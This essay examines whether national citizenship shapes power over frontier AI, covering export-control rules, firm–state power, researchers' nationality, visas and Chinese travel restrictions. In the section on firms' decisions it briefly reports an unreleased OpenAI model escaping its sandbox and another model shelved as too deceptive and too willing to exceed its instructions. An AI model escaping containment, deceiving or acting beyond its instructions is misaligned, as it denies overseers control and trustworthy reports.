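# Does National Citizenship Shape Power over Frontier AI When a Few Firms Dominate?

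## What the question asks: citizenship, firms and power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do almost all of this work, most of them American and the rest mainly Chinese. With so few companies involved, people outside them have reason to ask who controls the work. One form of that question is whether the citizenship of the companies' researchers, their owners, or the members of the public who live with the results affects what the companies build and release.

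Governments have begun to act as if nationality matters a good deal to power over frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. One argument that citizenship doesn't matter is that a company makes the decisions and its staff carry them out whatever their citizenship. The question is practical, but it is easy to muddle because "American power over AI" can mean the power of the American government, of American citizens, or of the Americans who work inside the companies.

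### Frontier AI and the firms that build it

Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also treats it as a subset of general-purpose AI, made up of the models at or near the state of the art. California's law SB 53 instead uses the amount of computation in training, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

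These definitions can classify the same model differently. A capability threshold rises whenever the leader improves, so yesterday's frontier model can lose that status without changing. If the threshold is a fixed amount of computation, more firms will cross it as chips get cheaper, even if they remain far behind the leaders. The capability definition is better for a question about power, because a firm's importance comes from having a system that others cannot match.

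A frontier firm is a company that trains frontier AI systems. Brundage and colleagues also include companies that significantly extend the abilities of an existing frontier model, but not those that only build products on another company's model.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, published a ranking in late October 2026 that combines nine sets of tasks into one score. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, with top scores of 58 and 57. Google's best model scored 50. The highest Chinese entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, scored 46, and the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, also Chinese, scored 32. These scores don't measure how far behind a model is in time. On tests of computer-security skill, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Z.ai's model six to seven months behind the leading closed models, which is within the one-year line.

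| Firm | Home country | Notable models in 2025 | Computing power in use, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 19 | 1.74 million |
| Google | United States | 12 | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | United States | 7 | 1.19 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | 5 | 0.62 million |
| Meta | United States | 3 | 1.00 million |
| Alibaba | China | 11 | no estimate |
| DeepSeek | China | 4 | no estimate |
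| Moonshot AI | China | 3 | no estimate |
| Z.ai | China | 3 | no estimate |

The model counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The computing figures are median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The estimates cover only the American firms, and for Google and Meta they cover only the frontier laboratories.

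AI computing power is more concentrated by country than by firm. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American firms in the table probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest runs less advanced models, recommendation systems and much else.

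Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025 and China with 30. It assigns a model to a country when at least one of the model's authors works at an institution there, so an all-Canadian team in San Francisco would add one to the American total. The figures therefore show where the laboratories are, but not the citizenship of the people who work in them.

They do identify the governments with the most direct hold on the firms. The home government of a frontier firm is the government of the country where the firm has its incorporation and its headquarters. (A company's own nationality is a separate legal notion, and does not depend on the passports of its employees.)

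### Whose nationality, and nationality in what sense

Three groups might matter here, for different reasons. Researchers know how to build the systems, and a firm is hampered if it loses them or cannot lawfully show them its work. Owners and executives hold formal authority, since they appoint management, supply money and approve releases. Any power the public has must come through markets or governments, and only citizens of a firm's home country can vote for the government that regulates it.

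The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Citizenship* (2006) defines a citizen as a member of a political community who has the rights and duties of membership. Citizenship, used here interchangeably with nationality, is thus a legal tie between a person and a state. It often coincides with birthplace, residence and being subject to a country's law, but it is distinct from all three.

An engineer born in India could be a Canadian citizen, live in California and work for the British subsidiary of an American AI firm. She would be subject to the laws of California and the United States but have no vote there. British company law would govern her employer, even though an American firm owns it.

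The country she counts as belonging to depends on the rule. If an employer in California shows a foreign person controlled technology or source code, US export law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* uses the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, which is Canada, not India. But according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the separate US rules on arms exports count every country where a person has held citizenship, so they also include India if she was an Indian citizen before she became a Canadian one.

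Suppose next that she obtains a green card, the American permit for permanent residence. She is still Canadian and still cannot vote in the United States, but the deemed export rule no longer applies to her. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* broadly defines a foreign person as someone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a refugee or asylum holder with protected status. This part of the law therefore treats some non-citizens the same way as citizens. Where a person's status is uncertain, the bureau's *Deemed exports* tells employers to ask the bureau, whose officials will look at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

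The employer in the example has a real counterpart in DeepMind, an AI laboratory that grew up in London and that Google bought in 2014. Tugendhat and Ahlberg write of it in *The Two Empires of AI*, "The building is in King's Cross. The sovereignty is in Mountain View." They expect that US export controls would bind the laboratory in a crisis. If they are right, a British citizen can live and work in Britain and still have an American official decide what she may do with her own research.

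### Decision power, veto power and influence

"Power over frontier AI" covers at least three abilities, and a person may have one without the others.

Decision power is the ability to choose what a firm builds, releases or withholds. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 and set a date later that month for publishing the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. The company decided to build the model, when to release it and on what terms.

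Someone with veto power can stop or delay a decision but cannot make it. Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company from China, for $2 billion, but the Chinese government later required Meta to undo the deal, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Blocking the purchase did not give Beijing any say over what Meta would build instead.

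Influence, which is weaker still, is the ability to change the odds of a decision that others make. A company executive who testifies about AI before a committee of the US Congress has influence over legislation but no vote on it. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses on AI in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of them rose from 13% to 37%, the largest of any group. These counts don't show how much the testimony has altered legislation.

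We need to distinguish these kinds of power because people regularly offer evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, a government can block a release without being able to direct research, and a researcher can influence colleagues without controlling the firm.

### The counterfactual test

To find out whether nationality itself matters, rather than the many things that accompany it, one can ask whether any decision about frontier AI would differ if one person's nationality changed and everything else stayed the same. Nationality might affect such a decision in three ways.

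The legal channel concerns how states treat a person. Examples include the deemed export rule and a set of Chinese rules in force since 15 September 2026. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the Chinese rules let the authorities keep citizens in the country. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that the grounds include suspected breaches of export control or technology trade rules that may threaten industrial or technological security.

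The allegiance channel concerns where a person's loyalty lies. A researcher might favour her own country's interests in her work, or pass secrets to its government, without anyone forcing her.

The coercion channel concerns who can put pressure on a person. Bloomberg's sources, again by way of InternetUA, say the spouses and children of certain Chinese AI and chip executives must get permission from Beijing before travelling abroad, even briefly. An executive in that position may do what the government wants without feeling any loyalty to it.

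In an invented case, Marta, a Brazilian on a work visa, leads the team that tests new models at an American frontier firm. Three executives decide on releases, and they usually take her advice. Then the US government requires a licence before any foreign person may work with the firm's next model. Marta applies for one, and while she waits, her American deputy runs the tests.

If Marta had an American passport and nothing else were different, she would run the tests herself. That would change her working life, but it might not change what happens to the model. If the deputy would have found the same faults and given the same advice, the executives release the same model on the same day, and the answer to the test is no. If only Marta would have noticed a dangerous fault, they delay the release, and the answer is yes. Even then, her nationality affects only her influence, because she has no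 decision power in either version.

Changing Marta's citizenship has less effect through the other two channels than one might expect. Her loyalties come from her upbringing and attachments, which stay the same when her passport changes. Her parents still live in São Paulo, so anyone who could threaten them before still can. The test isolates the effects of the legal status itself, such as a sense of duty that came with naturalisation or the protection of an American consulate.

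In life, nationality comes with family and upbringing, so this test may seem too strict. A test that changes all three together will usually find a larger effect, but it will measure the effect of national origin. A government that acts on that result by checking passports will miss the naturalised citizen whose family lives abroad and flag the foreigner with no ties to her country of birth.

A more serious problem is that the test can miss group effects when it is applied to one person at a time. It may show no difference for each foreign researcher in a firm, because each has a competent deputy, even though a rule that removed all of them at once would stop the work. Similarly, hardly any voter decides an election alone. When a rule or vote acts on a group, the test therefore has to change the nationality of the whole group.

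### A government's power is not its citizens' power

If the US government can make a frontier firm do something, American citizens have a small share in the control of AI only if two other conditions hold. Citizens must have some way to reward or remove the officials who use that power, and they must take those officials' actions on AI into account when they do so. A government can have strong control over its firms even where neither condition holds.

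China is the clearest example. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party commands the country's technology firms, even where their interests diverge from the state's. Chinese citizens cannot vote the party out, so its control over Alibaba or DeepSeek gives them no similar control over those firms. American voters can replace their president and Congress, but Segal finds no settled balance between the firms and the state in the United States. Americans therefore have more control over their government than Chinese citizens do, although that government's control over the firms is less certain than the party's.

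Opinion surveys offer limited support for this picture. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the Stanford index, reports that only 31% of Americans and 27% of Chinese trust their government to regulate AI properly, compared with 53% of people in the European Union. Trust doesn't measure control, since people can distrust a government they helped elect or trust one they have no say in. But the American and Chinese figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people in the two leading countries regard their governments' power over AI as their own.

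Officials can even use that power in ways that harm their own citizens. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones in June, so it switched the two models off for everyone, including Americans. If the order had worked as written, Americans would have kept an advantage over foreigners, but only as beneficiaries of the Commerce Department's decision.

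## The case that firms hold the power and passports do not matter

Most frontier firms are American, so if citizenship gave people power over frontier AI, Americans would be the likeliest to have it. Yet hardly any Americans have had a say in what OpenAI or Anthropic releases. A sceptic can build an argument on that observation:

1. A few firms take the decisions that matter about frontier AI.
2. People take part in those decisions through an office in a firm, shares in it or a contract with it, and citizenship confers none of these.
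3. States cannot or will not override the firms.

Therefore, citizenship does not shape power over frontier AI.

There is real evidence for each premise, although some of it supports a weaker claim than the sceptic needs.

### Decisions that firms took alone

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept it from the public and chose who could use it. *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, so the chosen organisations could start repairs before others.

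Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biological questions. Less than three months earlier, it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved users, is a less clear example of a firm acting alone, because Anthropic planned to deploy it in collaboration with the US government.

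OpenAI made several decisions to hold back in the months that followed. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, as Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. By 1 September OpenAI believed that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI itself had defined the level, run the tests and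 decided how to respond to the result.

Later that month OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, as Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

Decisions to withhold a model are better evidence for premise 1 than decisions to release one. A government can forbid a release it dislikes, but to get a model that the firm won't finish or hand over, it has to get the firm's staff to do the work. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, since firms make many decisions before they announce a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes controls on models during research, during use by the company's own staff, and after release.

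Firms also decide what customers may do with their models. In July 2025 the Pentagon accepted terms that barred it from using Anthropic's Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, as Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?* Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. Fried asks whether a company should have "a de facto veto over state action".

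The power a firm holds is a veto over how its own model is used. Anthropic could refuse to let Claude guide a weapon, but it could not stop the Pentagon from building that weapon with another supplier's model. The veto also depends on the firm keeping control of its model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot AI set out to do with Kimi K3, it can no longer cut off a customer who runs a copy and ignores the terms.

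### Office, shares and contract

Jain took part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra because of her post at OpenAI. A shareholder's votes, if she has any, depend on the number and class of her shares. An engineer at Cisco could work with Mythos Preview because Cisco was one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. An American without such an employer had no more access than a Brazilian in the same position.

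People do not acquire any of these positions by being born in a country or becoming naturalised there. A new American citizen gains the right to vote in federal elections, but OpenAI has no obligation to hire her or explain its decisions to her.

The positions differ in the power they bring. An executive may have decision power over a release. A customer usually has only influence, by complaining or taking her money elsewhere, and a very large customer has more influence than a small one. The sceptic can accept this because premise 2 is about how people get a part in the decisions, however large that part is.

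Citizens do have another route to the firms, through the governments they elect. If premise 3 is true, that route is closed.

### Why governments might not override the firms

The case for premise 3 often begins with money. Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research and development at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The ratio is about 33 to 1, but the figures are not directly comparable because they come from different years, the public one excludes defence, and the private one covers investment in general, not just research and development. Segal also quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country.

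The spending gap matters because a government without its own frontier model has to get one from a firm, which gives it a reason not to push that firm too hard. The gap doesn't by itself show that governments lack authority over the firms, since a city council can forbid a tower that it could never afford to build.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some support to the view that firms hold the power. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave most of them six months to do so, Fried writes. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, according to Segal. The government was evidently willing to punish Anthropic but could not stop using its product immediately.

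Segal argues that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared. Secrecy makes this worse. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, give the example of OpenAI declining to disclose GPT-4's size, its hardware, its training data or the computing power behind it.

A regulator who wants to limit a dangerous ability must first find out which models have it. If only the firm has run the tests, the regulator can trust the firm's results or write a rule so broad that it also covers harmless models. Not knowing what a model can do makes it hard for officials to direct a firm's research, but it is less of an obstacle to a ban, because they can stop the release of a model they do not fully understand.

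The evidence so far concerns what governments cannot do, but they may also choose to leave the firms alone. Singh and Reuel recount that early in his second term, Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety to remove checks that might slow development. But a government that could act and prefers not to still has veto power and may change its mind, so evidence of unwillingness supports premise 3 only while the unwillingness lasts.

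The premise is also more plausible for some states than for others. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Fried quotes, Pope Leo XIV observes that the private parties now driving innovation have more resources than "many Governments", which does not mean all of them. Segal suggests that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. A small country that hosts no frontier firm has little to threaten in return. A firm's home government is in a much better position, so premise 3 depends mainly on whether that government's legal powers work and whether the firm could escape them by moving abroad.

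### Bremmer's sovereign companies

In a well-known 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that technology companies now rival states. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, a summary of that essay, he says the companies have a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they created it, write its rules and own much of the infrastructure governments rely on.

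Bremmer's main example is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed Trump, who was still president, from their platforms. Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. No court or legislature told any of these companies to act. He grants that companies such as the East India Company had shaped policy before, but he thinks they worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge.

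"Sovereignty" is a strong word for this. Facebook could close the president's account, but it could not arrest him or tax his supporters. Bremmer accepts that corporations exist only because states' laws create them, and that their servers, money and staff are all on some state's territory. In a passage of the 2021 essay that appears in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, he adds that the companies "face constraints on their power to act". He describes companies that have decision power over their own services, and governments that keep a veto but may be slow to use it. This establishes premise 1 but not the "cannot" in premise 3.

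Bremmer's view of China has changed since 2021, when he placed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent beside the American companies as rivals to states. Four years later, none of the futures he sketched then had quite come about. *The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) contrasts a "technopolar" United States, where private technology companies and their leaders increasingly shape national policy, with a "statist" China, where even the largest firms operate at the discretion of President Xi Jinping. On his revised view, premise 3 is false for every Chinese frontier firm.

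Bremmer's account of the American side has also changed. In 2021 he described companies acting where the state was absent, but by 2025 he was describing some of their leaders as trying to take the state over. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress, then gained a large role in running the federal government. Bremmer compares this to a leveraged buyout, although he thinks the alliance may not last.

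This is evidence for the "will not" in premise 3, but it is stronger for some firms than for others. A government that does favours for Musk may still treat Anthropic harshly, as it did in 2026.

The revised thesis also implies that a firm's nationality matters. Bremmer argues that foreign governments hesitate to crack down on American technology companies partly because they fear Washington's reaction. If he is right, some of the power these companies have abroad comes from being American.

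### When states and firms strengthen each other

People who accept premise 3 often assume that whatever firms gain, states lose. Singh and Reuel reject this assumption. They define power between states and AI firms as the ability of either to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, and they sort the dealings between them by who acts and whether the other side ends up stronger or weaker.

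| | The other side gains power | The other side loses power |
|---|---|---|
| **A state acts** | It funds research or gives firms priority access to chips and energy | It brings antitrust cases, restricts exports or requires audits |
| **A firm acts** | It supplies surveillance or military tools | It keeps its models' workings secret or threatens to relocate |

Singh and Reuel use DeepSeek as an example of a firm strengthening a state. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023, and in January 2025 it released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's leading ones at a fraction of the cost. Chinese companies and agencies have since built DeepSeek's models into hundreds of products and government services, including surveillance systems that supply information to the security services and the military. The models also censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, because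 Chinese rules require their output to match "core socialist values". Singh and Reuel add that officials and state media have cited the company's success despite American export controls on chips as proof that China can compete.

DeepSeek and the Chinese government both gained power from this, which would be impossible if one side could gain only at the other's expense. The case is hard to place in a single cell of the table, though, because DeepSeek censors its models as the law requires, so the same conduct could count as a state restricting a firm. Singh and Reuel also acknowledge that they have no numerical measure of power, so they cannot tell which side gained more.

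The $109 billion that private investors put into American AI may have strengthened the American government, if it can obtain and use the resulting models. Anyone who argues that firms hold the power therefore has to show that firms can refuse the government what it wants, which their wealth alone doesn't prove.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Suppose that all three premises are true. The conclusion still does not follow, because the firms themselves may sort people by nationality.

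Imagine that a Norwegian company, Halden, has the best AI model in the world, and no government can restrain it. Its founders are afraid of spies, so they allow only Norwegian citizens to lead research teams, buy voting shares or use the newest model. Halden makes the decisions that matter, as premise 1 requires, and no state can override it, as premise 3 requires. Premise 2 is also true, because Norwegian citizenship doesn't give anyone a job at Halden, and almost no Norwegians will ever have one.

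Suppose a Canadian applies to lead the team that decides which abilities the next model should have. She is the best candidate, but Halden rejects her because she does not have a Norwegian passport. With one, she would have got the job, and if her judgement differs from that of the man who got it, Halden would have built a different model. All the argument's premises are true in this example, yet citizenship still shapes power over frontier AI, so the argument is invalid.

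The sceptic's argument is flawed because "citizenship confers no office" means only that being a citizen is not enough to get one. The conclusion requires that citizenship make no difference to who gets one. A medical degree doesn't confer a hospital job either, but it makes a big difference to who works as a hospital doctor.

Firms could have their own reasons to behave like Halden. They might fear espionage or hope for defence contracts. Some may be loyal to a country. Bremmer's 2021 classification includes the "nationalist" company, which earns profits worldwide but ultimately serves its home state.

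All eleven outside launch partners on the Glasswing list have their headquarters in the United States. This is only weak evidence of sorting by nationality, because it may just reflect where the largest software companies are, and the partners' staff hold many different passports.

A firm could apply a nationality rule to its staff long before it could apply one to its users. An employer can ask a few thousand staff for their papers, but in June Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

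A second gap in the argument is that a state that cannot override a firm may still be able to influence who works there. If a government refuses a researcher a visa, it leaves the firm's decisions in place but changes who helps make them.

The three premises support the narrower conclusion that citizenship by itself gives nobody power over frontier AI. To reach the broader conclusion, the sceptic would have to add a fourth premise, that nationality makes no difference to who gets office, shares or contracts, or to what people do with them. That would make the argument valid, but the new premise is very close to the conclusion itself, and the concentration of power in a few firms is not evidence for that premise. The evidence would have to come from how firms and governments treat particular researchers, owners and customers.

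## What researchers' nationality gives them, and what it does not

Frontier firms depend on researchers, and the American firms have recruited many of theirs from abroad. If nationality affects anyone's role in frontier AI, it probably affects the role of these researchers. It is hard to find out how many of the firms' researchers are foreign citizens, because the published counts measure something else.

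### Who builds frontier AI

People often claim that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The figure probably comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel cite the centre's finding that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were "foreign-born or foreign-educated".

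That finding doesn't establish the claim. It concerns leading researchers across the country, not the technical staff of a few firms, and it includes people with a foreign education, so an American with an Oxford degree could be part of the 70%. Khawam and Schnabel add that company-level figures are not public, so the claim about the laboratories may be right, but it is a guess.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed named individuals from a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that takes about one in five submissions. Of the 675, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American research institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

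Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the 41 worked for seven large technology firms, which include Google and Meta but also Apple and Tesla. So at most 41 worked at frontier firms, and probably far fewer, which is too small a number to tell how well those firms keep their Chinese researchers.

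The follow-up also leaves out people who never came. Researchers with a first degree from China made up 29% of the NeurIPS authors in 2019 and nearly half in 2022, while the share working at Chinese institutions more than doubled to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang think that more of the best Chinese researchers now stay at home. Khawam and Schnabel, citing the same series of studies, say that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. This is hard to reconcile with the 56% that Sheehan and Zhuang give for 2019, since the trend they describe would lower that share. Sheehan helped write the original study, so his account of it is probably more reliable.

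The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 25 (60%) of the 42 American companies on Forbes' 2025 list of top private AI firms, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms*. The most common countries of origin were India, with nine founders, China, with eight, and France, with three.

A firm counts toward the 60% if at least one of its founders is an immigrant, so the immigrant share of all founders may be lower. Most of the 42 companies don't train frontier models. The list also leaves out Google and Meta, which are publicly traded.

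### What birthplace and first degree leave out

None of these counts records citizenship. Sheehan and Zhuang call the country of a person's first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin", and origin is only a rough guide to citizenship. This measure counts a student from Chengdu who takes a first degree in Toronto as Canadian, and a Korean who takes one in Beijing as Chinese.

Birthplace is flawed in a different way, because it stays the same when a person gains a new citizenship or leaves a company. The Institute for Progress counts OpenAI as immigrant-founded because Elon Musk came from South Africa and Ilya Sutskever from Russia. Musk has been an American citizen since 2002. Both men have also left OpenAI, so their birthplaces are no evidence of who runs it now.

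Counting staff who are "foreign-born or foreign-educated" can greatly overstate how many are foreign persons under US export law. In a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, 700 might fit that description. If 100 of them are Americans who studied abroad, 600 are foreign-born. If 200 of those 600 have become US citizens and another 150 have green cards, the law would class only the remaining 250 as foreign persons, which is 25% of staff rather than 70%. If none had become citizens, the share would be 45%.

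Predictions about the effect of a nationality rule depend on which count is used. A ban on foreign persons would remove a quarter of this laboratory's technical staff, which is a serious loss but far less than 70%. For someone who fears foreign influence, a count of foreign passports could be too low, because it would leave out the 200 naturalised citizens and whatever ties they have abroad.

The 87% figure has a similar limitation. Some of those who stayed have probably become Americans, but the figure doesn't show whether they did so before or after deciding to stay. Legal status helped keep them in American AI if a green card or a new passport made staying possible, but it may have made little difference if they settled first.

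### What researchers can do inside a firm

Researchers' power starts with what they know. Yang Zhilin earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China, as Sheehan and Zhuang recount. The company now makes the highest-scoring Chinese models. Yang is one of the ten who left, and his career shows why such departures should not be judged by their number alone.

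Researchers can also threaten to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might quit unless he returned. He was back within five days. Investors were also pressing for his return, so the staff's threat was not the only cause, but the company would have had little left if they had quit.

Employees of different AI companies can also protest together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories had influence, but government officials would decide whether to act on the request.

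Researchers do not need American citizenship to influence a frontier firm. A Brazilian can understand a training method as well as an American can, resign as suddenly, and sign the same letter. A foreign researcher who is hard to replace may have far more influence over the firm than nearly all American citizens.

Using that influence may be riskier for a foreign researcher than for a citizen, though. Marta, the Brazilian head of testing in the earlier example, is in the United States on a work visa. If she resigns in protest, she must find a new sponsor or leave the country. An American colleague who resigns with her loses his salary but can spend a year looking for work. Her threat to resign is therefore less credible than his, unless rival firms are willing to sponsor her, as they may well be for a researcher of her standing.

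### Visas, green cards and the share filing

The usual work visa for such staff is the H-1B, which lets American employers hire foreigners temporarily for specialised jobs. Anthropic had 219 H-1B beneficiaries approved between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. That figure omits foreign staff who are on other visas or already have green cards.

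The terms of these visas depend on the government in power. Rahman reports that a judge blocked a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions, and that the administration has since proposed one of $103,265. It has also proposed to abolish the 60-day period in which foreign workers may stay in the country after losing a job. A frontier firm could easily pay the fee. Losing the 60 days would be worse for a researcher who wants to quarrel with her employer, since she would have no time to find another employer if she were fired.

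A green card removes most of this dependence, but getting one through an employer is slow, and the employer usually has to check first whether American workers are available for the job. The Justice Department accused OpenAI and a subsidiary of leaving such jobs off the public website where they routinely advertised other openings. Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it disagreed with the findings but settled so that it could continue the programme, which it called "critical" for staff who need immigration support. American law thus protects citizens who compete for these jobs, as well as restricting foreigners who already have them.

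Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI, learned in April 2025 that the US government had refused her a green card. Her colleague Noam Brown said she had lived in the United States for 12 years and now had to leave (Aaj TV, *Canadian OpenAI researcher denied US green card, says scientist*, 2025). He called her one of the best AI researchers he had worked with.

If Chen had been an American citizen, she would not have needed a green card, so her nationality affected where she could live. Whether it affected any OpenAI model depends on whether she could have done the same work from Canada and whether a colleague could have replaced her. Brown's praise is evidence that she was hard to replace, but a friendly colleague would probably praise her anyway.

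In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned of a different danger. Rahman reports that the company said its statements on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". On this account, a government annoyed with the firm's management could punish it by making trouble for its foreign staff, even if the researchers had done nothing.

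Companies list many risks in share filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that the administration has done this or plans to. But the risk is plausible. The administration had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in June the Commerce Department's order barred the company's foreign employees from two of its models. The administration has also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the main green-card programme for workers, although Rahman does not link the suspensions to the companies' politics.

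Such a threat gives the government influence over a firm even if the government never carries it out. Managers who employ hundreds of people on visas have a reason to soften a public statement that managers with an all-American staff would publish as written. Foreign researchers may also have a reason to keep quiet, especially now that the State Department reviews the online presence of every H-1B applicant. Some may have declined to sign *Pacing the Frontier* for this reason, but the signatures don't show how many.

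### Loyalty and the reasons people leave

Yao Shunyu, another Tsinghua graduate, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2025. In a public post, he said Anthropic's statements against China were a large part of his reason for leaving. He also thought most of his Anthropic colleagues disagreed with them.

His departure fits the allegiance channel, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. He moved from one American frontier firm to another, which took his skills away from Anthropic without giving them to China. If he was right about his colleagues, people of many nationalities shared his objection. He would presumably have felt the same the day after becoming an American citizen, so on the counterfactual test his citizenship made no difference, though his attachment to China may have.

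The follow-up of the 100 researchers also provides some evidence about loyalty. People who put China's interests first would have had good reason to return as Chinese AI improved and relations with the United States worsened, but most of the researchers did not. This doesn't show that the 87 who stayed are loyal to the United States, because a professorship or a high salary is enough to explain their decision. It shows only that Chinese origin was a poor predictor of working for Chinese institutions.

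Some Chinese researchers who leave the United States may be reacting to suspicion. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of high-profile US indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. A government that treats a group as disloyal may drive some of its members abroad and then take their departure as proof of disloyalty.

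### Chinese limits on travel

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) was an early report of travel restrictions on staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chinese agencies had begun to require people doing advanced AI work they considered strategically important to get approval before going abroad. Such limits had previously applied mainly to executives of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

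Bloomberg reported in September that the requirement now extends to some spouses and children, but did not describe a complete ban on travel. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that relayed the report, said it was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of all restricted staff. Both reports rely on anonymous sources.

China's public exit rules, in force since 15 September, allow exit bans on grounds of export control and technology security. They also allow a ban of six months to three years on citizens who return to China after illegal acts abroad that harm national security or interests, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the Taiwanese body that makes policy on China, said the rules give enforcement agencies more discretion. This especially concerns Taiwan because Beijing considers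 Taiwanese people to be Chinese citizens, whether or not they agree.

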